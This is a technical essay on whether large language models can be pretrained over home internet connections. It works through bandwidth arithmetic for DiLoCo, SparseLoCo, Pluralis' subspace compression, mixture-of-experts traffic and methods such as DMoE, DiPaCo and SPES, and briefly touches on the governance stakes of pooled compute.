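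Epoch AI expects clever engineering to deal with unreliable machines and untrustworthy owners. A long training run open to paid strangers would support this expectation if it survived real attempts to cheat and used few resources for checking. If networks had to repeat much of the work or fall back on approved participants, they would lose much of their size or their openness. Advocates would welcome reliable checks that used few resources, but such checks would also make Long's shutdown problem worse, because sabotage would no longer work.

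Estimates of how much hardware a pool could gather depend largely on which precedent they use. Folding@home suggests that a pool would fall well short of the frontier, while the digital currencies suggest that people will contribute on a huge scale if they are paid. Neither trained a large language model. Better evidence would be how many cards stay in a paid network for months, how much their owners earn after paying for electricity, and how many of the cards are actually in homes.

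Pooled hardware might also be more useful for running models than for training them. If ordinary machines could run a large open-weight MoE model at a reasonable speed and price, people would have access to capable AI even if pooled training failed completely. That would achieve the most modest of the three aims, but it would also concern regulators. If home machines were too slow, or could handle only small models, users would still depend on data centres.

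Even if pooling works technically, power over AI could remain as concentrated as it is now. Long notes that the owner of a large cluster can join a pool and earn a share of the model, while home machines cannot join a company's cluster. If ownership depends on how much computing power each member contributes, the biggest contributors get the biggest share. The advocates' political case would be stronger if thousands of small owners held most of the votes in a working network and had used them to decide something important. It would be weaker if a start-up or a few large contributors made the decisions, or if the new methods mainly helped large companies connect their own sites.

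The sceptics' main argument does not rebut the third group's view on regulation. A pool has to reach the frontier, which keeps moving, to compete with the largest companies, but it could cause harm by training any model that is dangerous in itself. Each improvement in hardware and methods makes that easier, however far ahead the companies are. Heim and Pilz will be right if the necessary chips stay in the hands of a few owners whom governments can identify. If many small owners could train a model above a legal threshold without anyone noticing, the rules would fail even if the companies kept their lead.

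## Whether home internet connections can carry the traffic of training

With ordinary methods, home connections are far too slow to train a large model. Epoch AI takes 60 megabits per second (Mbps) as a typical upload speed for consumers. It supposes that each node has a full copy of a model the size of DeepSeek-V3 and synchronises with the others after every step. The node then has to send and receive a 32-bit number for each of 671 billion parameters:

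2 × 671 billion × 32 bits ÷ 60 million bits per second ≈ 716,000 seconds, or about 8 days

Training on 14.8 trillion tokens in batches of 63 million takes about 235,000 steps, so the transfers alone would take about 5,000 years. By the same arithmetic, the largest model that could synchronise within ten minutes would have about 600 million parameters.

Researchers have tried to reduce this traffic in two ways. Some keep a full copy of the model on every node, but have the nodes synchronise less often and send less data each time. Others give each node only a few layers, so most of the traffic consists of those layers' outputs.

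### Synchronising less often

Most recent local-update training builds on DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind that Douillard, Feng and colleagues (2023), in *DiLoCo*, introduced. It has inner steps and outer steps. All nodes start a round with the same weights θ. Each then trains alone on its own share of the text for H inner steps, using an ordinary optimiser. At the end of the round, node r subtracts its new weights from the ones it started with, which gives its pseudo-gradient:

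Δᵣ = θ_old − θᵣ

The nodes exchange these, compute the average Δ̄, and take one outer step together:

m_new = β m_old + Δ̄

θ_new = θ_old − α (Δ̄ + β m_new)

Here m is the momentum, a sum of the averages from earlier rounds in which older ones count for less. It keeps the weights moving in directions common to several rounds. The constant β sets how slowly the older averages lose influence, and α sets the size of the outer step.

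Suppose one weight starts at 1.00, and two nodes finish their inner steps with 0.90 and 0.96. Their pseudo-gradients are 0.10 and 0.04, which average 0.07. The first round has no earlier momentum, so m is also 0.07. With β = 0.9 and α = 0.4, the weight moves by 0.4 × (0.07 + 0.063), or about 0.053, and both nodes start the next round with 0.947. The nodes exchange only one number for this weight per round, however many inner steps the round contains.

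Douillard and colleagues tested DiLoCo on a model with 150 million parameters, using eight nodes and 500 inner steps per round. The model reached a perplexity of 15.02 (lower is better), compared with 15.30 for ordinary data parallelism, which used the same amount of text and computation but communicated 500 times as often. Increasing the inner steps per round from 50 to 1,000 raised perplexity by only 2.9%.

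Reducing Epoch's 5,000 years by a factor of 500 still leaves ten years. Charles, Teston and colleagues simulated the same problem for DeepSeek-V3 in *Communication-Efficient Language Model Training Scales Reliably and Robustly* (2025). With 300 inner steps per round, the nodes needed links of 1.7 gigabits per second, 28 times a typical home upload speed, to spend even half their time computing.

Nodes also lose time if they stop work to synchronise. In the INTELLECT-1 run, they computed for about 38 minutes and then waited about 7 minutes for the exchange. *Streaming DiLoCo with overlapping communication* (2025) describes a method that largely removes this wait by synchronising different groups of weights in turn while training continues. According to Epoch AI, this would have allowed a model only two to three times as large before the exchange took longer than the computing, even though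 the computing took more than five times as long as the exchange in the actual run. A larger model would normally train on more GPUs, which would finish each round sooner and leave less time for a bigger transfer.

### Sending less each time

Nodes can also shrink the pseudo-gradient. Quantisation stores each value in fewer bits. INTELLECT-1 used 8 bits instead of 32, and Streaming DiLoCo used 4. Sparsification sends only some of the values, usually the largest. Both methods discard information, so nodes often add error feedback, saving what they left out and including it in later messages.

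SparseLoCo combines all of this with DiLoCo's long rounds. Sarfi, Thérien and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming the Communication-Performance Tradeoff in LLM Pretraining*, developed it at Covenant AI, the company behind Covenant-72B, and at universities in Montreal. Each node keeps an error memory eᵣ with one entry per weight. After its inner steps, it computes

eᵣ ← β eᵣ + Δᵣ

sᵣ = Q(Top-k(eᵣ))

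eᵣ ← eᵣ − sᵣ

and sends sᵣ. Top-k picks the k largest entries, positive or negative, in each block of 4,096 weights. Q rounds them to one of four levels, which takes 2 bits. The fading constant β is 0.95. Every node then averages the messages it has received and subtracts α times the average from the shared weights. There is no separate outer momentum.

This example uses a block of only four weights, with k = 1, and ignores the rounding. If the first pseudo-gradient is (0.9, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1), the node sends 0.9 and stores (0, 0.3, −0.2, 0.1). If the next is (0.1, 0.4, −0.1, 0.2), the memory becomes (0.1, 0.685, −0.29, 0.295), and the node sends 0.685 for the second weight. This includes that weight's change from the first round, sent one round late and slightly reduced.

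Sarfi and colleagues compared the methods on a 512-million-parameter model with eight nodes. Ordinary training reached a loss of 2.69, DiLoCo 2.76, and SparseLoCo 2.70 when it sent about 3% of the values. In ordinary training each node made 2,445 transfers of about 1 GB, or 2.5 TB in all. With SparseLoCo it made 163 transfers of 17 MB, or 2.8 GB in all, roughly 900 times less. Compressing further, to 0.8% of the values, raised SparseLoCo's loss to 2.79.

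Sending 3% of the values works better than sending all of them, probably because the error memory does much the same job as DiLoCo's momentum, adding up changes over several rounds. DiLoCo's loss rose from 2.76 to 2.87 without outer momentum. It stayed at 2.76 when each node kept its own momentum and deleted the largest entries after every round, as SparseLoCo does with its error memory.

Covenant-72B used SparseLoCo with k = 64. For each value it sent, a node needed 12 bits to give the position among 4,096 (since 2¹² = 4,096) and 2 bits for the value itself:

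64 × 14 bits ÷ 4,096 weights ≈ 0.22 bits per weight

This is 146 times less than 32 bits. The table shows the effect on one upload of a 72-billion-parameter pseudo-gradient over a 60 Mbps connection.

| Format | Size | Upload time |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, all values | 288 GB | 10.7 hours |
| 8-bit, all values | 72 GB | 2.7 hours |
| 4-bit, all values | 36 GB | 1.3 hours |
| SparseLoCo, 64 of every 4,096 values | 2 GB | 4.4 minutes |

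If the same settings worked for DeepSeek-V3, with 30 inner steps per round as in Covenant-72B, a node would upload 18 GB about 7,800 times. These uploads would take around seven months at 60 Mbps. Epoch's estimate of 5,000 years is therefore for a method that nobody would use over the internet.

Downloads are a bigger problem. Each node has to fetch the messages of all the others, which is about 37 GB per round with 20 nodes. Downloading that much would take 10 minutes at 500 Mbps and 25 minutes at 200 Mbps. Covenant-72B's nodes computed for 20 minutes per round, so a node with a home connection of 60 Mbps up and 200 Mbps down would have spent more time communicating than computing.

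Lidin and colleagues report a much shorter communication time of 70 seconds per round, with nodes limited to 500 Mbps down and 110 Mbps up. Given the sizes above, the upload alone should take more than two minutes at 110 Mbps. They also cite 12 seconds for an 8-billion-parameter model, whose upload should take 16 seconds with the same compression. Both figures would fit much better if the limits were in megabytes per second, which would make them eight times as high. Until someone resolves this discrepancy, the 70-second figure is weak evidence about what home connections can do.

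The download also grows with the number of nodes, reaching about 2 terabytes per round with 1,000 nodes. A server could average the messages and send every node the result, but different nodes pick different weights, so the average of many messages would contain a value for nearly every weight. It would be about as large as an uncompressed pseudo-gradient unless the server compressed it again, which would discard more information.

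### The price in quality

Local-update training does not give exactly the same result as ordinary training, because the replicas, full copies of the model that train separately, drift apart during each round. Charles and colleagues measured the effect by training models of 35 million to 2.4 billion parameters with one, two, four and eight replicas, synchronising every 30 steps. With eight replicas, the loss was 3.9% higher than in ordinary training at 35 million parameters and 1.1% higher at 2.4 billion. At 10 billion parameters, the loss was slightly lower than in ordinary training with two replicas and 0.3% higher with four.

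Such small differences matter because loss falls very slowly as computation increases. One of the formulas that Charles and colleagues fitted to their results is

loss ≈ 19.2 × N^(−0.0985) × M^(0.0116)

where N is the number of parameters and M the number of replicas. Going from one replica to eight raises the loss by a factor of 8^0.0116, or 2.4%. To undo this with a larger model, N has to grow by a factor of 8^(0.0116 ÷ 0.0985), or about 1.28. The study used 20 tokens of text per parameter, so computation grows with the square of N, and the extra cost is 1.28², or roughly 1.6 times.

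Epoch AI draws a similar figure of 1.5 times from the same study and says that, naively, 10,000 nodes would need six times as much computation as a data centre. This matches a rule in which every eightfold increase in nodes multiplies the computation needed by 1.5, since 10,000 is about 8^4.4 and 1.5^4.4 is about 6. The formula above gives nearly nine times as much computation.

Both numbers are very uncertain, because the measurements stop at eight replicas and the extrapolation goes more than a thousand times further. Charles and colleagues also tried other formulas, and the one that best predicted held-out results includes the number of replicas in the exponent of N, so it would extrapolate very differently. The penalty also depends on model size. By the study's own formula for ordinary training, the loss gap at eight replicas corresponds to about 2.2 times the computation for the smallest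 model but only 1.25 times for the 2.4-billion-parameter one. The estimate of six times could therefore be too pessimistic for much larger models.

It could also be too optimistic, because each replica's share of the batch shrinks as replicas are added. In the study, the best batch size grew only with about the cube root of the number of replicas. By that rule, 10,000 replicas would share a batch about 23 times as large as one replica would use alone, so each would process less than a four-hundredth as much text per step. Tests with eight replicas don't show whether training would still work well under those conditions.

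Tests with more replicas have had mixed results. In the original DiLoCo experiments, where every added replica brought its own text and computation, perplexity fell from 15.02 with 8 replicas to 14.91 with 16, but was 14.96 with 64, so quadrupling the text and computation brought no gain. This may not be wholly due to DiLoCo, since ordinary training also benefits less and less from larger batches, and the model was tiny. In the July 2026 version of their paper, Sarfi and colleagues add tests with 16 and 32 replicas and find that SparseLoCo keeps its advantage over DiLoCo. That is encouraging, although DiLoCo is easier to beat than ordinary training.

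*Agora* (Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues, 2026) points to a practical limit on the number of replicas. It describes how Pluralis trained Pluralis-8B, an 8.6-billion-parameter model, over the internet. The slowest part of the model had 16 replicas, and the engineers chose not to add more because they expected the copies to drift further apart and slow learning enough to outweigh the gain in speed. All these tests involve tens of replicas, but a pool of home machines would need thousands if each machine trained its own copy.

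DiLoCo and SparseLoCo require each participant to hold a full copy of the model's training state, which home machines could not do for a large model. The training state of a 72-billion-parameter model takes up about 1.15 terabytes, enough to fill 36 cards with 32 GB each, and Covenant-72B's nodes had at least eight B200s apiece. The two methods therefore suit small data centres, while a single gaming card could use them only for models of up to about 2 billion parameters. For anything larger, a group of cards would have to share each copy. With 10,000 cards in groups of 100, there would be only 100 replicas, and Epoch's rule would put the penalty at about 2.5 times instead of 6, but the cards within each group would have to exchange data at every step.

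### Splitting the model by layers

Pluralis has done the most to adapt pipeline parallelism, in which each node passes its layers' activations to the next, to home connections. In *Pluralis' Multi-party Training Stack*, Snewin gives the example of a 7.5-billion-parameter model that reads 4,096 tokens at a time and represents each as a list of about 4,000 numbers. The activations at one boundary between nodes total 67 MB and take about 5 seconds to send at 100 Mbps. Training takes many millions of forward and backward passes. With a boundary after each of the 32 layers, transfers would take nearly 3 minutes in each forward pass, and each backward pass would send back gradients of the same size.

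Compressing activations is harder than compressing pseudo-gradients because each layer works on the previous layer's output, so errors build up. *Subspace Networks* (Ramasinghe, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by changing the model so that its activations are compressible from the start. A language model keeps a list of numbers for each token, and each layer adds its output to those numbers. In a subspace network, all layers may add only combinations of the same few fixed directions, so a node can send the amount of each direction instead of the whole list.

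With one direction and a list of three numbers, this is easy to see. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8, 0), a layer can add (3, 4, 0), which is 5 times the direction, but not (3, 4, 1). The node sends 5, and the next node multiplies it by the direction to recover (3, 4, 0) exactly. In general, with d numbers per token and k directions stored in a d × k matrix U, the node sends

(X − P) U

where X holds the activations and P is a part that depends only on the input text and the tokens' positions, which both sides know. The receiver multiplies by the transpose of U and adds P back. To keep every layer's output within these directions, Pluralis builds each output matrix as W = Z Uᵀ and trains only Z. Pluralis-8B has a width of 5,120 and uses about 51 directions, so its nodes send a hundredth of the usual data. In Snewin's example, the transfer time falls from 5 seconds to 0.05.

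The compression loses nothing in transit, but it limits what the model can represent. Pluralis-8B has 8.6 billion trainable parameters, while the same design without the restriction would have about 12 billion. Ramasinghe and colleagues report that models with billions of parameters learn as well with compression over 80 Mbps links as without it over 100-gigabit links in a data centre. The largest test does not settle this, because Avraham and colleagues compared Pluralis-8B with a data-centre run that used the same compression. Their comparison shows the effect of unreliable machines and delayed averaging, but not how much better an unrestricted model would have been. Nearly all the evidence comes from Pluralis, though Snewin mentions a successful outside replication with a 1-billion-parameter model.

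Splitting a model by layers still requires averaging, because several nodes usually hold copies of the same layers and have to keep them similar. In Pluralis-8B, these nodes averaged 5% of their weights every 20 steps, covering all of them every 400 steps. The averaging ran in the background, so a node might complete several steps before the average came back. To preserve the updates from those steps, the node added the difference between the average and the weights it had sent to its current weights.

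Avraham and colleagues estimated that a participant in this run would have to send and receive up to 113 Mbps, or 186 Mbps with more precise averaging. In both cases, about 40 Mbps is activations and their gradients, and the rest is averaging. In simulations, more averaging rounds were incomplete at 50 and 100 Mbps than at 200, although nearly all the data still got through. Pluralis required a download speed of at least 200 Mbps and a delay of no more than 80 milliseconds. A typical home upload speed is 60 Mbps, well below even the lower estimate. An earlier Pluralis run accepted many participants with less than 100 Mbps, but it processed only 36 billion tokens in just over three weeks, compared with 500 billion in 40 days for Pluralis-8B. Slower connections were only one of several differences between the runs.

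### The square-cube law

Advocates argue that traffic becomes less of a problem as models grow. Max Ryabinin and others called this the square-cube law in a 2023 paper on pipeline training, according to Epoch AI. A layer of width d has roughly 12d² weights, so its forward pass takes about 24d² FLOP per token, but the layer passes on only d numbers per token. Doubling the width quadruples the computation but only doubles the traffic, so a node needs half as much bandwidth for the same amount of arithmetic.

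The reasoning is correct as long as each node keeps the same number of layers. But a wider layer takes up more memory, and a home card has little to spare. Once the card is full, doubling the width means that it can hold only a quarter as many layers. The computation per token on that card stays the same, because it depends on the number of weights there, but the traffic still doubles. The ratio of computation to traffic therefore halves, instead of rising with width as the law describes.

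In training a dense model, a 32 GB card such as the RTX 5090 can hold the training state of about 2 billion weights, which take 12 billion FLOP per token. At half its rated speed, the card would process nearly 9,000 tokens per second. At DeepSeek-V3's width of 7,168, it would send about 4 Gbps of activations and gradients without compression, or 40 Mbps with 100-fold compression. At twice that width, the compressed traffic would be about 80 Mbps. Home connections can therefore handle the widths of today's large models only if the compression works as well as Pluralis says.

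Better compression might offset the extra traffic from wider models. Avraham and colleagues used 40 directions for a model of width 2,048 and about 51 for one of width 5,120, so the number of directions grew much more slowly than the width. If that continued, traffic would hardly increase, but two models are too few to establish a scaling law, as they acknowledge. Pluralis also moves the optimiser state to the computer's ordinary memory, which leaves space for more layers on the card and so helps with traffic.

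Delay is a separate problem that more bandwidth does not solve. In the Pluralis-8B run, results returned to a coordinating program between stages, so each extra stage added a round trip. Participants' nodes typically spent 139 milliseconds communicating for every 276 milliseconds of computing, and could do both at once. But for fast cards with slow connections, communication took at least one and a half times as long as computing, which left the cards idle part of the time. Above the entry requirement, delay and the type of GPU limited the run's speed more than bandwidth did.

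Pluralis-8B had seven stages. A model with 671 billion parameters would need 336 stages of 2 billion parameters each. At a typical delay of 28 milliseconds per stage, delays alone would add more than 9 seconds to a forward pass. The cards could stay busy by working on many pieces of text at once, since a large batch contains thousands. But the software would have to coordinate far more transfers than it has so far.

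Long inputs add further traffic when several nodes split one text between them. The attention mechanism compares every token with those before it, so the nodes have to exchange data about their parts in every layer. *Mixtures of Subspaces for Bandwidth Efficient Context Parallel Training* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that compresses this data by more than 95%, and uses it to train billion-parameter models on inputs of over 100,000 tokens. The slowest links in these tests ran at 300 Mbps, five times the typical home upload speed, so this kind of training might require machines with faster connections than home machines have.

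### What remains of the objection

Bandwidth is now a manageable constraint on training large models over the internet, at least across tens of small data centres that can each hold a full copy of the model. However, Epoch AI notes that many of the techniques remain untested at scale or in combination.

The objection is stronger for home machines. They have to split the model, so they depend on a compression method whose effect on quality is still uncertain for large models, and they need faster uploads than a typical household has. A pool could select people with fast fibre connections, as Pluralis in effect did in its 2026 run, where the median participant had a download speed of 703 Mbps. But this would exclude many of the gaming cards that advocates count in the world's idle hardware. Even the 40 Mbps of activation traffic, running day and night, would add up to about 13 terabytes of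 uploads a month, which is far more than an ordinary household uses and more than some internet providers would allow.

Reinforcement learning needs less traffic, because most of the machines only generate text and send it back for scoring. They can work with weights that are a few steps out of date while they download new ones in the background. A 32-billion-parameter model takes up 64 GB at 16 bits per weight, which is a 43-minute download at 200 Mbps, and the text the machines send back is tiny by comparison. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model of that size, this way, and Epoch AI reports that the machines generating text used four times as much computing power as those updating the weights. But reinforcement learning improves a model that someone has already pretrained.

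The tests of layer splitting also provide little evidence about MoE models, because Pluralis-8B is dense. If an MoE layer's experts were spread over several homes, tokens would have to cross the internet within layers as well as between them.

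## What a mixture-of-experts design makes easier and harder

An MoE model saves arithmetic, the resource home graphics cards have most of. But it needs far more memory than a dense model that does the same arithmetic per token, and usually more network traffic, while home machines are short of memory and bandwidth. Pan and colleagues are right that an MoE model divides into pieces small enough for a gaming card, but in a pool those pieces may be in different houses and have to exchange data over the internet.

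### The traffic between experts

With expert parallelism between homes, each token's 7,168 numbers, about 14 KB at 2 bytes each, would have to travel to 8 experts in each of DeepSeek-V3's 58 MoE layers, and each expert would return a result of the same size:

7,168 × 2 bytes × 8 experts × 2 directions × 58 layers ≈ 13.3 MB

The backward pass repeats the exchange with gradients, so training on a single token moves about 27 MB. Each home sends out its own tokens and returns results for other people's, so on average it uploads the full 27 MB for each token of its own. At 60 Mbps, this upload takes about 3.5 seconds. The arithmetic for the token takes 6 × 37 billion FLOP. A card that sustained 33 trillion FLOP/s, about a sixth of an RTX 5090's rated speed, would finish it in 7 milliseconds and then have to wait for data. Even with 100,000 homes uploading continuously, the traffic for DeepSeek-V3's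 14.8 trillion training tokens would take about 17 years.

There are several ways to reduce this traffic. DeepSeek sent tokens to the experts in 8-bit form, though it kept the results at 16 bits. It also limited each token to four servers per layer. Each server received one copy of the token, passed it among its eight GPUs over fast internal links, and added up the results before returning them. Together, these measures cut the 13.3 MB to about 5 MB. Open Athena's model, as Wojdyla describes it, shrinks each token from 6,144 numbers to 3,072 before sending it to the experts.

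A pool could copy DeepSeek's approach, because one expert's training state takes only 0.7 GB and a 32 GB card could hold about 45 experts from the same layer. With at most four cards per token and the same number formats, the transfers would take 1.3 seconds, still about 200 times as long as the calculation. If Pluralis' 100-fold compression worked inside MoE layers, combining it with the four-card limit would cut the transfer time to about 18 milliseconds, which is comparable with the 7 milliseconds the calculation takes. However, the Pluralis-8B run tested the compression only in a dense model.

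These exchanges take considerable time even in data centres. DeepSeek's servers were linked at 50 GB/s per GPU, nearly 7,000 times the speed of a home upload, and communication between them still took about as long as the computing. DeepSeek hid most of this time by overlapping the two. *Expert Coupling in MoE Pretraining* (2026) gives measurements for a 12-layer model with 128 experts per layer. When the experts were on one eight-GPU server and each token used two of them, the exchanges took 13.5% of each training step. Spreading the experts over four servers raised this to 44.8%, and with six experts per token it reached 60.4%.

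The company behind the coding tool Cursor has met the same problem on racks of 72 GPUs with very fast links. Sul, Brown and colleagues report in *Mixture-of-Kittens* that MoE layers could take up more than half of the company's training time and that communication had become the limiting factor. They rewrote the whole layer as one GPU program that overlaps sending and computing, which made training 1.41 times as fast. Overlapping works when sending and computing take similar amounts of time, so it would achieve little in a pool where one took hundreds of times as long as the other.

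Network delay adds to the problem. *Piper* (2026) counts four exchanges per MoE layer, two in the forward pass and two in the backward pass. DeepSeek-V3 would need 232 in all, and each has to finish before the next can start. At the 28-millisecond delay typical of Pluralis' network, they would take 6.5 seconds. The GPUs could process other text while they wait, but this would take extra memory and bandwidth.

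A dense model with the same arithmetic per token would be much easier to spread across pooled GPUs. If its 37 billion parameters were divided evenly among 61 layers, each layer would have about 10 GB of training state. A 32 GB card could hold three whole layers and would exchange data only with the cards before and after it. Each token would generate about 0.6 MB of traffic instead of 27 MB. A single MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 11.5 billion parameters and 184 GB of training state, so it would need six cards, which would have to exchange data partway through the layer. The dense model would perform worse, though, because it would lack the extra experts.

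### The Decentralized Mixture of Experts

The Decentralized Mixture of Experts (DMoE) layer, which Ryabinin and Gusev designed in 2020, sends tokens between homes. In a pool of the size they planned for, with computers constantly joining and leaving, no participant could keep a complete list of the experts and their addresses. An ordinary router would also be too slow because it scores every expert for every token.

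Their router arranges the experts in a grid. In two dimensions, each expert has a row and a column. The router calculates one score for each row and one for each column, and an expert's score is the sum of the two. A grid of 1,024 by 1,024 has room for about a million experts, but the router calculates only 2,048 scores. Some places in the grid are empty, which leaves room for new experts if more volunteers join.

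The participants jointly store the addresses in a directory called a distributed hash table, which file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent also use. Each computer keeps a list of only a few others, but it can find any entry by querying one computer after another. The number of requests per lookup grows with the logarithm of the number of computers, so a lookup in a network of a million computers takes about 20 requests.

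Suppose the router must choose two experts from a small grid. It gives rows 1, 2 and 3 scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.5, and keeps the best two, rows 2 and 3. The directory lists experts in columns 1, 2 and 6 of row 2, and in columns 2 and 5 of row 3. Columns 1, 2, 5 and 6 score 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.4. Adding each expert's row and column scores gives the highest totals to the experts at row 2, column 2 (1.6) and row 2, column 6 (1.3). The computer looks up their addresses and sends them the token.

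When an expert does not respond in time, the layer scales up the others' shares so they still add up to one. With shares of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, losing the second expert changes the rest to 0.57, 0.29 and 0.14. The computers regularly save their experts' latest weights in the directory, so another machine can take over an expert whose computer has left.

Each computer also starts on new batches while it waits for results from earlier ones, so some updates arrive after the weights have already changed. Ryabinin and Gusev argue that this does less harm in an MoE model than in a dense one, because two pieces of text will probably use different experts. To keep many batches in progress at once, the cards discard intermediate results and recalculate them in the backward pass. Recalculating adds about a third to the computation, but without it some tests would have run about nine times slower.

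The experiments tested delay and failure separately from scale. In one, four gaming cards ran a network of 224 blocks with artificial delays. The system ran at nearly full speed even with delays of almost 200 milliseconds, while ordinary model splitting slowed down sharply. Rented GPUs in the eastern and western United States and western Europe gave similar results. Finding four experts took 0.3 seconds in a directory with 100 computers and 0.8 seconds in one with 10,000. With the larger directory, a model with 58 mixture-of-experts layers would spend about 44 seconds on lookups in each forward pass, unless the computers stored the addresses.

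Ryabinin and Gusev also trained models to recognise handwritten digits and to predict text from a small collection of Wikipedia articles. Long delays slowed learning in every model, but much less in the DMoE models, especially those with the most experts. The language model had 256 experts in 16 layers and used four at a time. It learned slightly better when a tenth of the requests failed, probably because random failures kept it from memorising its small training set. A large model trained on trillions of tokens is unlikely to benefit from failures in this way, but it might well tolerate them.

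None of this solves the bandwidth problem. A computer can hide a delay by working on another batch, but every extra batch adds traffic. Ryabinin and Gusev report that their speed tests used 100 to 200 Mbps, even though each token was only 1,024 numbers long. The experts in those tests were also unusually well suited to slow links, because they did about four times as much arithmetic for the same traffic as the experts in DeepSeek-V3. Each had about 25 million weights, or some 25,000 for every number in a token, compared with about 6,000 in DeepSeek-V3.

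Ryabinin and Gusev recommend going further in that direction, with larger experts and shorter lists of numbers. Developers of large models have instead used many small experts. DeepSeek has many in each layer and picks eight at a time, and Open Athena picks eight from 384. A pool could use a few large experts and send less data for the same amount of computation, but it would lose any quality gained from using many small ones.

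### Experts trained separately

Several groups have changed the MoE design so that people can train experts separately and join them later. *DiPaCo* (Douillard, Feng and colleagues, 2024) routes each document once, based on its first 32 tokens, and the rest of the document follows that fixed path through the network. Developers can therefore sort all the text before training and give each node the documents for its path, so no tokens have to travel between nodes.

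The paths share modules. The largest DiPaCo model had two levels with 16 alternative modules each, which makes 16 × 16 = 256 possible paths. Each module belongs to 16 paths, and the nodes that train these paths average their changes to it every 150 steps, as in DiLoCo. Each path has 150 million parameters, so its training state is about 2.4 GB and would fit on almost any gaming card. Once the model is trained, a user needs to run only one path at a time.

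This model matched the perplexity of a dense one with 1.3 billion parameters after 45% less training time, but only when it chose a new path every 64 tokens during testing. Its 256 paths of 150 million parameters also do about 30 times as much arithmetic per step as the dense model. Douillard and colleagues say they assume that computation is plentiful and communication is limited. That might describe a pool of gaming cards, if their owners were willing to pay for the electricity.

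They also tested 64 paths that shared no modules. The model reached a perplexity of 12.76, better than the 13.37 of 64 paths built from shared modules. When they increased the number further, the separate paths began to overfit, learning their own small share of the text too closely and doing worse on new text. A pool with thousands of members therefore could not simply give each one a separate expert.

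Sukhbaatar, Golovneva and colleagues (2024), in *Branch-Train-MiX*, start from a finished dense model instead. They make several copies and train each on its own subject, such as mathematics or computer code, with no communication between the copies. Then they combine the copies into one MoE model, using the feed-forward blocks as experts and averaging the remaining weights. A final round of training teaches a router to choose between the experts. This round trains all the experts together, as in ordinary MoE training, so it would bring back the traffic between homes unless someone with a data centre ran it.

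FlexOlmo, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, avoids joint training at the end. Each data owner trains an expert alongside a frozen copy of the same public model, so the experts can be combined afterwards, and an owner can later withdraw its expert. In the same year, McAllister and colleagues proposed decentralised diffusion models for image generation. They sort the training images into groups and train a separate model on each group, and a small router combines the models' outputs when generating an image.

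These methods remove most of the traffic, and they come closest to the popular idea of many people each contributing an expert. But each participant trains a complete network, so one card's memory limits that network to about 2 billion parameters. Branch-Train-MiX and FlexOlmo also need a good model to start from, which somebody else has to train. They are better suited to adding knowledge to an existing open-weight model than to building one from scratch.

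### Training a few experts on each machine

SPES (Sparse Expert Synchronization) keeps the usual router, which chooses experts for every token, and still sends no tokens between nodes. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining A Large Language Model using Distributed GPUs*, developed it at the Hong Kong Polytechnic University and the phone maker OPPO. Every node has a full copy of the model but trains only part of it. Call the shared weights, such as those for attention, ψ, all the experts Φ, and the experts that belong to node i Φᵢ. Each round has three steps:

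1. Every node trains ψ and Φᵢ on its own text for H steps. Tokens can still pass through the other experts, but those stay frozen.
2. Each node uploads its new ψ and Φᵢ. A server averages the N versions of ψ and takes each expert from the node that owns it.
3. The server sends the complete new model to all nodes.

This saves memory because a frozen weight has no gradient or optimiser state, so the node stores one number for it instead of four. Under DiLoCo a node stores 4(|ψ| + |Φ|) numbers, where the bars mean "number of weights in". Under SPES it stores

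4|ψ| + |Φ| + 3|Φᵢ|

Zhang and colleagues' 2-billion-parameter model has about 0.6 billion shared weights and 1.5 billion expert weights. It ran on 16 nodes, each assigned one of the 16 experts in every layer, or about 0.09 billion weights in total. DiLoCo would store 8.4 billion numbers per node, and SPES would store 4.2 billion. Measured memory fell by less than half, from 55 GB to 35 GB, probably because it includes activations, which SPES does little to reduce.

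Communication fell by 33%. The saving is all in uploads, because each node still has to download the whole model. Smaller uploads suit home connections, which usually upload more slowly than they download.

The weakness of this method is that experts learn slowly. If a node's text needs an expert that another node owns, the expert does its work but does not change. With 16 nodes, only about a sixteenth of the tokens that reach an expert help to train it. Zhang and colleagues therefore let similar experts learn from one another early in training. Every 300 steps, the server finds the K = 4 experts whose input weights most resemble those of expert j, and moves its weights φⱼ a little towards theirs:

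φⱼ ← φⱼ + α × (average of φₖ − φⱼ over the K similar experts)

With a merging strength α of 0.1, a weight of 1.00 whose four counterparts average 0.60 becomes 0.96. The strength falls steadily to zero over the first 12,500 steps, after which the experts develop separately. In a test with a 1-billion-parameter model, merging raised the average score on eight benchmarks from 48.99 to 50.95.

The same model scored 50.02 when trained centrally and 49.79 when trained with DiLoCo. SPES scored higher than both, but the lead means little. About three quarters of its advantage over central training comes from BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions on which all three models did worse than they would have by always answering yes. Without BoolQ, the lead shrinks from 0.93 points to 0.29. In a separate test on four nodes, with twice as much text, SPES averaged only 49.7. Other settings may have differed,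 but a gap of this size suggests that differences of a point are mostly noise. The results are good evidence that SPES did no serious harm at this scale, but only weak evidence of any improvement.

The scores also fell as the number of nodes rose, from 50.6 with two nodes to 49.5 with eight, and were lower when nodes synchronised every 200 or 400 steps instead of every 50. A large pool would make the shortage of training much worse. Each expert in DeepSeek-V3 processed about 460 billion tokens on average. If 256 nodes each owned one expert per layer, an expert would learn from fewer than 2 billion of those tokens.

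Zhang and colleagues describe their 16 nodes as connected over the internet, but the nodes were far more powerful than home computers. Each was a server with 720 GB of RAM and an L40S, a data-centre GPU with 48 GB of memory. Ethernet linked the servers at 17 gigabits per second, nearly 300 times a typical home upload speed. The larger models, with 7 and 9 billion parameters, ran on servers with eight data-centre GPUs each. Even the 2-billion-parameter model needed 35 GB of GPU memory, more than an RTX 5090 has.

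The slow links might not have mattered much, though. For the 2-billion-parameter model, a node would upload about 2.8 GB and download 8.4 GB per round, which takes 12 minutes in total at 60 Mbps up and 200 Mbps down. With the settings used for most of the run, computing one round would take about two hours at 33 trillion FLOP/s. SPES could therefore probably train models of this size over home connections if somebody reduced its memory use enough to fit on a gaming card.

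### Why the largest models do not fit

Storing the full copy is much harder for a model like DeepSeek-V3. Its 671 billion weights take up 1,342 GB at 2 bytes each, which would fill 56 cards of 24 GB before any training began. Moving frozen experts into the computer's ordinary memory would not help, because home computers rarely have more than 128 GB.

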